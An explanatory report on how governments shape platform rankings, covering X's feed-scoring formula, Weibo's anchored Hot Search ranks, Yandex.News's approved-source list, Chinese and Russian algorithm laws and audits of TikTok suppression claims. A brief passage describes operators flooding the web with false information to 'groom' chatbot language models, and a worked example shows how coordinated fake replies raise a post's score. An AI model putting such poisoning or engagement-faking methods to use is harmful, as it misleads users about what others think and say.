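# How states manipulate platform rankings and run AI-driven networks of fake accounts

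## What does it mean for a state to manipulate a ranking?

Social media apps and search engines show users only a small fraction of what is available. A ranking system is the software that decides which posts, results or topics a user sees and in what order. Recommendation systems, which offer things the user did not ask for, are one kind. Governments care about the order because it affects what people pay attention to and can affect their political attitudes, as it did in an experiment on X's feed that Nature Asia (2026) summarised.

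State manipulation of a ranking is an attempt by a government, or people working for it, to change what a platform's software shows users while hiding the government's role from them. Some governments work through the company that runs the platform. Others pay for visibility or run fake accounts whose activity the software counts as public interest.

### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to study because it publishes much of its ranking code. Notes published with the code describe the May 2026 version (X, 2026), and *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* reported a further release on 13 August (Hutchinson, 2026). Other platforms use their own signals and weights, and mostly keep them private.

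When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow. To find these, a model turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, and the system picks the posts that best match the user. The pool contains a few thousand posts, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of the August code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

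Next, a model estimates how likely this particular user is to react to each post in various ways: to like it, reply, share it or watch the video, but also to mute the author or report the post. X's notes list fifteen such reactions, and JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

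Unwelcome reactions carry negative weights. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The formula applies these weights to forecasts of how likely one viewer is to react in each way, not to counts of past reactions. Because reports are rare, their forecast is usually tiny and needs a large weight to affect the ranking. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

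After computing the sum, the ranking system applies rules that promote, demote or filter posts. X's system cuts the score of an author's second post in the feed to 62.5% of its original value and the third to 43.75%. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it boosts some little-seen posts from small accounts. It then keeps the top 50 posts, runs visibility checks that can put a post behind a warning or remove it, and shows 35. These checks are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a post can disappear from recommendations while the author's followers still see it.

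Demotion means lowering an item's place in a ranking without removing it from the platform. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, the lawyer Daphne Keller also counts leaving a post out of recommendations as demotion. That usage is sensible because the effect on the author is much the same.

The ranking weights change often. When Twitter first published them in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to a reading relayed in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Twitter had already revised the file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the releases by a user named Mick.

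Changing a single weight can change what kind of posts a feed shows. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, because angry replies count as replies. In a comment in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. (JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to the base weight of 5, which quadruples it.) The size of the effect is Bier's own figure, but the direction is plausible. Users could not have told from their feeds that the ranking had changed.

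### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a share 10, and the system is comparing two posts for one user.

| | Like | Reply | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.115 |
| Post B after coordinated replies and shares | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Post A's score is 1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20, so it starts well ahead of B. Then a group of accounts replies to B and shares it. The model now predicts that this user is also more likely to reply to B and share it, so B overtakes A even though the user is no more likely to "like" B than before.

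The coordinated activity raises the predictions only if the model uses data that fake accounts can change, such as reaction counts or the records on which engineers later train it. X's formula has no term for raw counts, but its notes list engagement counts among the data that the system fetches about each post. An outsider cannot tell from this how far a burst of fake replies would move a prediction.

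The company could produce the same reversal without fake accounts. If it halves A's score, A falls to 0.10 and B leads with its original 0.115. It can also undo the effect of the fake accounts by removing the points for B's predicted replies, which drops B from 0.29 to 0.14, below A again. X appears to be building a tool of this kind. Mick found labels in the code for posts that fish for replies, with a note that the system does not count predicted replies for posts with those labels. The public code omits the last switch, which would show whether the rule is active.

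### Trending lists, search results and chatbots

A trending list ranks topics, usually by how sharply the number of posts about them has risen, and many people see the same list. The volume of posts therefore matters more in a trending list than in a personal feed.

A search engine responds to a query, which Keller calls a "pull" model, in contrast to the "push" of recommendations that users didn't ask for. The engine indexes the web and ranks pages by relevance, credibility and other criteria that vary with the query. For example, Google favours recent pages for current events but not for cooking, according to *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (Withrow and Weissmann, 2025). Someone who wants to change the results needs pages that match what people type, and likes are of little use.

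A chatbot may answer without showing a list of results. Its language model, an AI system that generates text, composes the answer from what it learned in training and often from web pages it looks up. A state that wants to influence the answer therefore targets the text the model draws on. In the foreword to EEAS (2026), a threat report by the EU's diplomatic service, EU foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas described operators who flood the internet with false information to "groom" language models, so that it appears in their answers.

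### Three routes to the same result

A government can change the ranking rules through the platform. It may order a company to demote a topic, pressure it informally, or control it closely enough that orders are hardly necessary, as with Weibo in China and Yandex in Russia. The change can be made at any stage, affecting which posts become candidates, how much a reaction counts, which scores the system lowers, or which posts the last filter removes. The author sees only that the post did badly, as most posts do. Keller warns that platforms' responses to legal pressure would be "effectively invisible" if demotion were the only public evidence of them.

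A state can also buy visibility. An advertisement does not have to compete on predicted reactions, because the advertiser has paid for its place. X's software even reorders ordinary posts so that advertisements appear beside suitable ones. A state can also pay influencers, or specialists who get pages to rank well in search. An advertisement that names the government behind it is open persuasion, but paid promotion becomes a problem when the audience cannot find out who paid for it.

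A state can also fake engagement, the signals that the ranking counts, such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. A fake-account network is a set of accounts run together that pretend to be unconnected people. Platforms call this practice coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A persona is an invented identity, with a name, picture and history, that an operator uses to post. A bot is an account whose actions are wholly or partly automated. Either can exist without the other, since a human may write all of a persona's posts and a bot may have little or no personality.

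Some operators put little effort into personas. In a collection of investigators' essays by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), Jacob Wallis describes 940 accounts that Twitter linked to the Chinese state in 2019. Some had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment before switching together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests.

In practice, operators mix these methods. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a plan for Facebook that combined lifelike personas with paid advertisements. The plan was in the working papers of people who probably worked for a private Chinese firm with provincial governments as clients.

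### Where manipulation begins

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or behaviour. It is covert if it hides who is behind it. Researchers disagree about whether an influence operation must be covert by definition. The Atlantic Council (2021) defines a geopolitical influence operation as any that a state coordinates or supports to influence an audience in the state's interests, which would include an embassy's signed posts. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, requires at least some covert activity. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) describes deliberate activities by "threat actors", so the analyst must decide beforehand who is a threat.

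The concealment requirement is more useful here because it separates manipulation from public diplomacy, in which a state argues its case under its own name, however one-sidedly. It also applies to every state, including a democracy whose contractor runs fake accounts. The EEAS definition covers only foreign interference, so it excludes governments that deceive their own citizens. Eneken Tikk and Mika Kerttunen, writing in the collection by Jackson and colleagues, caution investigators against assuming that only adversaries run such operations.

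Even so, open and covert activity overlap. Spamouflage, a covert pro-Chinese network of fake accounts, once posted a video about the pandemic in the United States that Venezuela's foreign minister then shared openly with 1.7 million followers.

Lawful regulation is harder to distinguish from manipulation. A statute on ranking that legislators debate in public and courts can review is not manipulation in the sense used here, though it may still be a bad law. Keller argues that in the United States, an order to demote lawful speech faces the same constitutional scrutiny as an order to delete it. Withrow and Weissmann, of the think tank R Street, fear that too much regulation of how platforms curate content invites government control over the flow of information. A public statute can also authorise unpublished orders, so an order may still be manipulation even if it has a basis in law.

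Brazil shows how hard it can be to decide whether a state has manipulated a ranking. Its electoral law covers recommendation systems, and every provider with more than 5 million monthly users there must file a compliance plan with the electoral court, according to The Brazilian Report. X's August code contains a filter, written for that law, that keeps certain posts out of recommendations. The same month, the court gave X 24 hours to explain why its recommendations had left out more than 1,500 candidates' accounts, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database. The filter may well be the reason, but that is an inference. Everything in the case happened under a public law, yet people can still reasonably dispute whether the state, or the company's reading of its law,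 skewed the recommendations.

Ordinary campaigning uses many of the same tools. Parties, including governing parties, openly buy labelled advertisements and ask supporters to share them. A campaign becomes covert when the party hides the sponsor or invents supporters. In a country where party and state overlap, it can be hard to tell which of them is running the operation.

Real grassroots groups also coordinate. João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos, in the same collection as Tikk and Kerttunen, describes how activists can send members of WhatsApp groups to a YouTube video to increase its views and watch time. This activity may look much like a fake network's in a ranking system's data. The difference is whether the participants are who they appear to be and whether a concealed sponsor directs them, and engagement counts don't measure either.

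OpenAI's 2026 case falls on this border. The operators posed as Americans and complained on X that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They linked to genuine news stories, and many real Americans already shared the concern. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that argument, so its evidence about the accounts deserves more weight than its interpretation of the campaign. Investigators can also mistake organic posts for part of an operation, and Jackson and Smith note in their introduction to the collection that this can get real people censored.

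### The Breakout Scale

Investigators may find an operation that no one else noticed. To compare how far operations spread, many investigators use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 and explained further in the 2022 collection. The scale is based on how many platforms an operation is on and how many communities (groups of like-minded people with a common source of news) it reaches.

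- Category One: it stays on one platform and within one community.
- Category Two: it appears on several platforms without leaving its original community, or reaches several communities on one platform.
- Category Three: it is on several platforms and reaches several communities on each.
- Category Four: it leaves social media, and mainstream outlets report its material uncritically.
- Category Five: celebrities amplify it, including politicians and others with a large following.
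- Category Six: it causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a direct effect in the physical world or in policy, legislation or diplomacy.

The categories fit single moments better than whole campaigns. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums and mostly drew no reaction, which put it in Category Two. Then the British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn unveiled leaked trade documents that the operation had planted online before a general election, which moved it to Category Five. In its report, OpenAI placed a second Chinese campaign, which opposed US tariffs and technology policy, in Category One.

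Nimmo designed the scale to measure potential impact while an investigation is still under way. People have to see a message before it can affect them, but they may see it without believing it. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six frameworks and found that only Nimmo's scale and EU DisinfoLab's own index give clear scoring instructions. The scale suits operations that seek a mass audience. *Towards A New Toolkit* notes that it is weaker for those that don't, such as personas that build relationships inside a community. An operator who wins the trust of a few dozen people in one group would rate Category One, however much those people came to rely on the persona.

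## How have China and Russia controlled the rankings on their own platforms?

The two best-documented cases of state control over a ranking are Weibo, a Chinese site similar to X, and Yandex, Russia's largest search engine. China's internet regulator has repeatedly punished Weibo in public over its list of trending topics. Russian officials mostly pressed Yandex in private meetings, which former employees later described to journalists.

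### Weibo's Hot Search list

Hot Search ranks about fifty topics that Weibo users are searching for and discussing. On 27 January 2018, the Beijing office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, told Weibo to suspend this and several other lists for a week. It accused the company of promoting users' posts that contained pornography and ethnic discrimination, as Luo reported in *Sina Weibo closes 'hot' lists after rebuke* (2018).

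Weibo accepted the criticism and promised closer cooperation with state media. The next day it barred 38 hashtags from the trending list for three months because it suspected that someone had paid to promote them. The posts stayed up. Sixth Tone's *Don't Highlight the Hype, Internet Office Tells Weibo* reported that a search for one of the hashtags that Monday returned more than 500 results.

Hot Search returned in February with a state-media article about rural revitalisation above the top-ranked topic, a place it did not have to compete for. Chiu and Shen's *Microblogging site Weibo reveals big changes after government rebuke* also describes a new section called "New Era", apparently after Xi Jinping's political ideology, containing only government-friendly material. None of these reports mention an order to put the article at the top, so Weibo may have offered the space to satisfy the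 regulator.

On 10 June 2020, the CAC froze the list for another week and told its Beijing branch to fine Weibo. *Web Regulator Slams Weibo for 'Disturbing Online Order'* (Mowbray, 2020) reported that the notice accused Weibo of disrupting online communication and publishing illegal information, but its only detail was a reference to an incident involving someone surnamed Jiang. Many people took this to mean a scandal about an executive at Alibaba, one of Weibo's largest shareholders. *Regulators punish Weibo for cutting info about Alibaba exec's scandal* (Song) reported that Weibo's alleged offence was throttling information about the scandal.

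If that reading is right, the state was punishing a platform for manipulating its own ranking. The list also drew wide criticism for being easily swayed by money, according to the state-run Global Times. The regulator may well have wanted a list that companies could not buy and that also suited the government.

In September 2025 the CAC penalised Weibo again, together with the video platform Kuaishou, because trivial posts had flooded their trending lists, according to The Express Tribune's *China fines Kuaishou, Weibo over content violations* (2025). Weibo promised to upgrade its algorithms and favour topics of public value over celebrity trivia, China Daily (2025) reported. The CAC also penalised ByteDance's news app Toutiao and Alibaba's UC Browser in the same campaign, according to Caixin Global's *China Penalizes Toutiao, UC Browser in Crackdown on Trending Topics* (2025). In 2018 the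 regulator had complained mainly about illegal content, but by 2025 it was also judging which legal topics deserved attention, since celebrity gossip is usually legal.

### Fixed places on a moving list

The orders show that the state cared about Hot Search, but not how Weibo arranges the list from day to day. Cui and Kertész (2022), in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, tried to infer this from the ranks alone. They recorded the list every five minutes from 22 May to 29 September 2020, with a gap during the June freeze, and their main analysis uses the period after it. They removed the advertisements, which took up the third and sixth places, and kept the top 48 of the remaining hashtags.

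Weibo published a formula for the ranking in August 2021, after criticism that it was making money from the list:

hotness = (searches + discussion + reading) × interaction rate

Almost no new hashtags entered the list between midnight and 7 a.m., a much sharper drop than the nightly fall in users' posting. If a formula like this had decided everything, the list would have followed users' behaviour fairly smoothly. Cui and Kertész concluded that people were controlling the list.

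They also measured "rank diversity", the number of different hashtags that held a given rank during the period. On a list that topics keep joining and leaving, this number should be low at the top, where the biggest topics stay for a long time, and rise smoothly towards the bottom. On Hot Search it fell sharply at ranks 8, 16, 28 and 33. Fewer hashtags than expected passed through these ranks, as if something was keeping some hashtags in place.

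Cui and Kertész tested this idea with a simple simulation of 500 items that started with random scores. At each step, the program picked one item at random, added a point to its score and updated the ranking. Without interference, this produced a smooth diversity curve. They then added an "anchor" at one rank. An item below the anchor could pass the anchored item only by beating its score by a set margin, and the anchored item needed the same margin to pass the item above it. This produced a deep valley in the curve at the anchored rank, much like the valleys in the real data.

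The simulation shows that anchoring could have caused the pattern. It doesn't rule out other arrangements, such as editors filling a few places by hand, but these would also be interventions.

Politics seems to have played some part in which hashtags were anchored. Among hashtags that stayed at one rank for more than two hours, international topics, mostly political, made up a much larger share at ranks 8, 28 and 33 than at six ordinary ranks. Most hashtags that left the list from rank 33 were also about international politics, including one on Britain's suspension of its extradition treaty with Hong Kong. Anchoring a hashtag stops those below from overtaking it but also stops it from climbing, so Weibo could have been keeping the Hong Kong story in view or keeping it out of the top ten.

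Weibo itself is a much more likely source of the anomalies than outsiders, because it can set a rank directly. Fake accounts can add searches and posts, but they would struggle to hold a topic at exactly eighth place while everything around it moves. Cui and Kertész say that the motive is unknown, and the data cannot show whether Weibo was following a government instruction, guessing what officials wanted or serving a commercial interest. Weibo redesigned the list in 2021, and it now has a "positive energy" slot above all the ranks, so at least some of the promotion is done openly.

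### Officials and the Yandex homepage

Yandex.News was an aggregator that grouped articles about the same event and ranked the resulting stories. Its top five stories appeared above the search box on the Yandex homepage. A company director quoted in *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation* (Daucé and Loveluck, 2021) said that about 20 million people saw them each day in 2017.

Officials from Russia's presidential administration first visited Yandex in 2008, soon after the war with Georgia. *'Toxic assets' How Russia's invasion of Ukraine tore Yandex apart*, Reiter's 2022 investigation for the independent outlet Meduza, cites Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex's news service, as saying that the officials wanted only Kremlin-approved sources on the homepage and access to its controls "in the event of war". The company's managers talked their way out of complying, but the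 visits continued.

In 2014, during the conflict over Crimea, Yandex itself changed its news service to rank domestic outlets higher in each country, so Russians saw less of the Ukrainian version of events. The service had been showing Russian and Ukrainian headlines side by side, with the same people described as separatists, militia or defenders. Tatyana Isaeva, who ran the service at the time, later said that this distorted readers' view of events. The authorities were also accusing the service of spreading unpatriotic news, so it is hard to separate the editorial reason for the change from the political one.

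In 2015, officials asked for a list of three to five approved sources. A Yandex employee who helped compile the list told Reiter that the two sides settled on 15. They chose from the 50 most-cited outlets, but included some from outside the top 20 because the administration liked them. Yandex agreed to use the list "if necessary".

Russia's parliament adopted the aggregator law in June 2016. From 1 January 2017, it made aggregators with more than a million daily visitors liable for any material they displayed from outlets not registered with Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator. To comply, Yandex removed unregistered and foreign outlets, including Meduza and the BBC's Russian service, from its top stories. Former employees told Reiter that Yandex also introduced the list of 15 outlets, which was much more restrictive than the law required. The list left out Novaya Gazeta and the radio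 station Ekho Moskvy, although both were registered.

When Reiter asked about the list, Yandex replied that an algorithm chose the top stories using only registered media, as the law required. Yandex said the algorithm based its choices on the number of articles about an event, how quickly they appeared and how interested readers were. It did not say whether it had narrowed the sources further.

### How a smaller pool changes the top stories

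A government can change a ranking by restricting which sources a platform may use, even if the ranking rule stays the same. Suppose an aggregator ranks stories by how many outlets cover them. Of 100 outlets, 60 report a protest and 40 report a song contest, so the protest comes first. The government then limits the aggregator to 20 of these outlets, of which three report the protest and 12 report the contest. The contest now comes first, and inspecting the code would not reveal why, because the code has not changed.

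Something similar seems to have happened on 26 March 2017, when the opposition politician Alexei Navalny led anti-corruption protests across Russia. A headline about them appeared on the Yandex homepage just after noon and soon vanished. The Moscow Times reported that for hours afterwards, while police detained hundreds of people in Moscow, the top stories included Ukraine's refusal to admit Russia's Eurovision contestant and a death sentence for Yemen's president. The local feed for Moscow carried news of a spring festival and warnings of icy weather.

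Navalny accused Yandex of burying news of the protests on state orders. The company admitted that it had "lagged behind the picture of the day" but denied any manual interference. Its algorithm relied on a topic's popularity and the authority of the sources covering it, and state media had either ignored the protests or referred to them only as "unsanctioned meetings". Yandex suggested that this had led the algorithm to rate the story as less relevant. Four experts, including two former employees, told The Moscow Times that the explanation was credible but incomplete, because the new law had removed so many sources.

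Yandex's explanation may have been true, but if Reiter's sources are right, it omitted that the company had negotiated a list of acceptable outlets with the presidential administration. In that case, the government's influence did not come from the law alone.

Local officials had already influenced Yandex's ranking by adding sources. During Moscow's 2014 city elections, Yandex's database included hundreds of district newspapers and government websites, many of them new. The Russian outlet RBK found that a city-owned company sent publishers flattering news about the mayor, as Daucé and Loveluck recount. The publishers reworded each item so that Yandex would not recognise the copies as duplicates, then posted them on these sites. The algorithm counted this as wide coverage and ranked the stories higher.

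### Checking the insiders' account

Daucé and Loveluck studied Yandex.News from the outside, comparing the sources it claimed to use with the stories it displayed. In December 2019 its public database listed 7,107 sources, including state agencies, regional newspapers and opposition sites that the government had blocked. The researchers recorded the news on the homepage every two hours throughout June 2020 and collected 3,011 references. They used a server in France, but spot checks from Russia gave the same results.

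Only 14 outlets appeared. The state news agency RIA Novosti had 494 references, the news site Gazeta.ru 386 and the newspaper Izvestia 352, together about 41% of the total. The same 14 were the only ones to appear in the rest of the year. State-owned outlets supplied a little over a third of the June references. Nearly all the others came from private media that Daucé and Loveluck class as loyal to the government.

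Large outlets dominate news aggregators elsewhere too, so concentration alone would be weak evidence of state control. Daucé and Loveluck cite an earlier study of Google's Top Stories in the United States, where 20 sources accounted for more than half of the articles but more than 650 others appeared at least once in a month. Yandex's top five did not include a similarly wide range of occasional sources.

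The registration law doesn't explain this either. Ekho Moskvy was registered and was among the ten outlets whose links Russians shared most on social networks that June, yet it never appeared in the top five. A hidden list would explain its absence. Reiter's sources, who were former employees, named 13 of the 15 outlets on the list, and 11 of these are among the 14 in the audit. The sources could have known of the audit, which came out a year before Reiter's article, but they also named two outlets that it had not found. A small change to the list over the years could account for the difference.

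Evidence of pressure that both sides kept private is rarely much stronger than this. The audit recorded what users saw but not who chose the sources. For that we rely on insiders, many of whom are anonymous and some of whom may have wanted to distance themselves from the company's conduct. In the Chinese case, the regulator's published orders establish who acted and when, but officials wrote them for the public and chose what to disclose. The orders show that the state punished Weibo but don't identify any political story it wanted Weibo to promote or bury.

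Researchers have tested Yandex's search results less thoroughly. In April 2020 the website TJournal found that Yandex searches for Navalny returned only negative content, which Yandex called an "experiment". DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* compared Yandex with Google from Russian internet addresses on 16 and 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. In searches for "protests", only one of Yandex's top ten news results reported factually on the anti-war demonstrations in Russia, while every result on Google's first page discussed them.

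The researchers compared only a few queries over two days. Google has its own ranking rules, and the law required Yandex to remove some outlets altogether, so the comparison can't separate demotion from blocking. The law less easily explains the results of their image searches. Yandex found no pictures of Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor who had interrupted a live state television broadcast with an anti-war sign, even when they searched from an American address.

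### The sale of Yandex.News

The war made the news on Yandex's homepage a crisis for the company. On 1 March 2022, Gershenzon wrote publicly that at least 30 million Russians were seeing a page on which there was no war, and he called on former colleagues to change it. Employees asked managers to remove the news from the homepage. Five people who attended the meeting told Reiter that the chief executive, Yelena Bunina, said removing it would bring ten minutes of glory, after which nothing would have changed except that Yandex would be gone. Others at the company feared nationalisation.

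On 28 April, Yandex announced the sale of Yandex.News and its recommendation service, Zen, to the social media company VK. VK's head was Vladimir Kiriyenko, whose father Sergey was first deputy chief of staff in the presidential administration. According to Reiter's sources, Sergey Kiriyenko already oversaw the news on Yandex. The company said that talks had begun in late 2021, before the invasion, but people close to both firms' leadership denied this. One Yandex manager said they were "gladly forced" to sell.

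### The law on recommendation algorithms

China's main rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. The OECD's *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2025) still listed them in December 2025. They cover personalised feeds, rankings and search filters on services in mainland China, but not TikTok's services abroad. The English text is in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

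Article 14 forbids companies from using algorithms to create fake likes, comments or shares, manipulate topic lists or search rankings, or control hot search terms. Yet Article 11 requires them to have mechanisms for manual intervention and to "vigorously present" information that fits mainstream values on front pages, in hot searches and in topic lists. A company can therefore move a topic up the list to promote official values, but not to benefit a shareholder. The provisions do not define "mainstream value orientations", so in practice the regulator can decide which promotions are allowed.

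The pool of sources is restricted too. Article 13 requires a permit for online news services and bars them from distributing news from organisations outside a scope set by the state. (Article 12 is easy to misread in English. DigiChina's translation encourages "content de-weighting", which sounds like demotion, but the Chinese term normally means removing duplicates.)

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the regulator within ten working days of launch and supply a self-assessment. Regulators can inspect the systems and order changes. A company that breaks Article 14 first receives a warning and a deadline. If it refuses to comply, or the case is serious, the authorities can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan and suspend updates to its service, as they did to Hot Search in 2018 and 2020. The fine is trivial for a large platform,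 so suspension is the more serious threat.

The same provisions require companies to explain the basic principles of their algorithms and to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Switching them off would not remove a state-media item from the top of a list that everyone sees.

China has continued to add to these rules. In June 2026 the CAC released an industry agreement under which platforms are to tighten oversight of trending topics and recommendation algorithms for content about businesses, according to MLex's *China pushes platforms to curb misinformation on businesses, entrepreneurs* (2026). A separate campaign that year dealt with unfair pricing and how orders are allocated on delivery and ride-hailing apps (China Daily, *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms*, 2026), and had little to do with news.

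Russia's aggregator law works mainly through liability, which makes unregistered sources too risky to use. It doesn't tell companies how to rank stories, but it does restrict foreign ownership of aggregators. A later law, No. 408-FZ, has applied to recommendation systems more generally since October 2023. It requires services to tell users that they use such systems and to publish the rules for them, and Roskomnadzor can block services that don't comply. A published description of the algorithm would not have exposed the arrangement that Reiter's sources describe, because the important decision was which 15 outlets the algorithm could choose from.

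## What is known about government pressure on TikTok, X and other global platforms?

Critics have accused China, the United States and the European Commission of shaping what global platforms show. The evidence in each case is weaker than that against Yandex, where former employees described a list of approved sources and an outside audit found almost the same outlets. Usually, either the pressure is well documented but its effect isn't, or users notice a strange result but nobody outside the company can establish the cause.

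### TikTok under ByteDance

The Chinese company ByteDance created TikTok and ran it in the United States until January 2026. Critics alleged that TikTok's recommendation system hid subjects that the Chinese government censors at home, such as Tibet and the Tiananmen Square massacre.

In 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, a group based at Rutgers University, compared the number of posts under sixty hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. The ratios were badly skewed for some subjects, and the institute concluded that TikTok was probably suppressing them on purpose. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, object that the institute used lifetime totals without adjusting for differences in the platforms' ages, users and countries of operation. Instagram is several years older, so posts about earlier events had longer to accumulate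 there. India banned TikTok in 2020, which would reduce the number of TikTok posts on subjects that Indians care about, regardless of how TikTok ranks them. Other critics tried the same comparison with placebo hashtags, which should show no gap if the method works.

There is also a more basic problem. A count of posts measures what people uploaded, whereas the allegation is about what the system recommended.

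The institute's next study, *The CCP's Digital Charm Offensive* (2024), looked at what users would see and argued that TikTok's algorithms promoted Chinese Communist Party narratives and suppressed criticism of them. According to KQED, the institute traced much of the pro-China content to entities with state links, including media outlets and travel vloggers who posted blandly about Xinjiang. TikTok forcefully denied the claim. What users see is better evidence than hashtag totals, but a state that pays for a large supply of cheerful travel videos could fill the results even if the ranking did not favor them.

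The US government made more careful claims about TikTok in court than many politicians made in public. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations or leave the market, and TikTok sued. In its filings, the Justice Department alleged that the company could collect bulk information about users' views on gun control, abortion and religion, the Associated Press reported (Tucker, 2024). The government also argued that China could force ByteDance to manipulate the feed and that Americans would be unlikely to notice. But it acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had done this in the United States, according to the appeals court's opinion in *TikTok v. Garland* (2024). It did say that ByteDance had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands.

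The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 based on the data-collection argument, so it didn't need to decide whether anyone had manipulated the feed. The public evidence indicates a risk of covert manipulation in the United States but doesn't prove that it has happened.

### TikTok after the sale

On 22 January 2026, ByteDance handed TikTok's US operations to a joint venture. American and other investors hold 80.1%, including 15% each for the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to Reuters' *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). Suspicion quickly shifted from the Chinese government to the US government, because Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump.

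Two days later, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed a protester, Alex Pretti. Users soon complained that they couldn't upload videos critical of Trump or of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or that nobody was seeing them. On 26 January the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, said, without giving details, that his office had "independently confirmed instances" of suppression. He asked the state's Justice Department to determine whether TikTok had broken Californian law. TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre, which it said had caused a cascade of system failures.

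Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other academics, several at New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics, tested the two explanations in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They tracked public videos from 1 to 29 January whose description or metadata contained keywords from three groups. The first group was about the shootings in Minneapolis and included "ice", "alex pretti" and "renee good" (a woman whom an ICE agent had killed earlier that month). The second group, which included "trump" and "epstein", was political but unrelated to the shootings. The third, which included "recipe" and "oscar", was not political. The data covered more than 100,000 videos, according to Michigan Public (2026).

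TikTok posts on every topic dropped to almost zero on 25 January, the morning of the reported outage. If TikTok had been suppressing politics, posts with political keywords should have fallen while posts about recipes did not. Mentions of ICE and the two victims recovered about 24 hours later. Total views followed the same pattern for political and non-political videos. A winter storm was cutting power across much of the eastern United States at the time, and Oracle has three data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, which was in the storm's path.

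An outage would also explain why so many people believed they had found censorship. Reason (2026) pointed out that users were posting heavily about Pretti when the system failed, and that people who expected censorship were quicker to notice and report missing views than people posting about something else.

The researchers acknowledge gaps in their analysis. They couldn't see individual feeds, so they couldn't test the complaint that "For You" pages contained less politics. They also couldn't check private messages, where users said TikTok was blocking the word "epstein". Because the keywords caught posts both for and against Trump, TikTok could have suppressed one side without changing the total if it had also boosted the other. That would have taken some coordination during a system failure, but the analysis could easily have missed a small number of suppressed posts.

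### Comparing the two political sides

Ibrahim and Girmay did separate the sides in an audit they ran three months after the sale. They chose 67 accounts in advance for their positions on immigration enforcement, Trump or Israel and Palestine. Every hour from 3 to 28 April, they recorded the public view counts of the accounts' recent videos, 2,753 in all, then compared views per follower.

The hourly readings on Israel and Palestine are weaker evidence of suppression than they first seemed. When the researchers pooled them, the difference between the two sides had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶, which means that chance would almost never produce such a gap if each reading were independent. But a video with 10,000 views at noon will have about 10,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no information. The researchers estimated that the 173,050 readings contained as much information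 as about 960 separate videos, and those came from a few dozen accounts.

Ibrahim and Girmay therefore used a single value for each account. The gap was then no longer statistically significant, with p-values of 0.81 for Israel and Palestine and 0.71 for Trump. To check the method, they randomly assigned the accounts to sides 3,000 times, which removes any real effect of politics. The pooled test still found a significant difference 95% of the time, while the account-level test found one about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

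The sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel one, and large accounts tend to get fewer views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic. The only clear difference that remained was that viewers were more likely to like, share or save anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos. This fits an enthusiastic audience better than suppression, although a platform could in principle demote posts that draw strong reactions.

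The audit is good evidence against drastic suppression, but milder suppression remains possible. Only 31 accounts on Trump and 25 on Israel and Palestine had usable data, and the immigration group was too small to support any conclusion. The results rule out a gap so wide that a random account from the favoured side would have better reach than a random account from the other side about three times in four. By the usual rule of thumb, that is a large effect, so the abstract's claim to rule out moderate effects as well goes too far. The view counts are also worldwide totals. If the new owners had demoted something only in the American feed, views from countries where ByteDance still runs the app would have hidden part of the drop.

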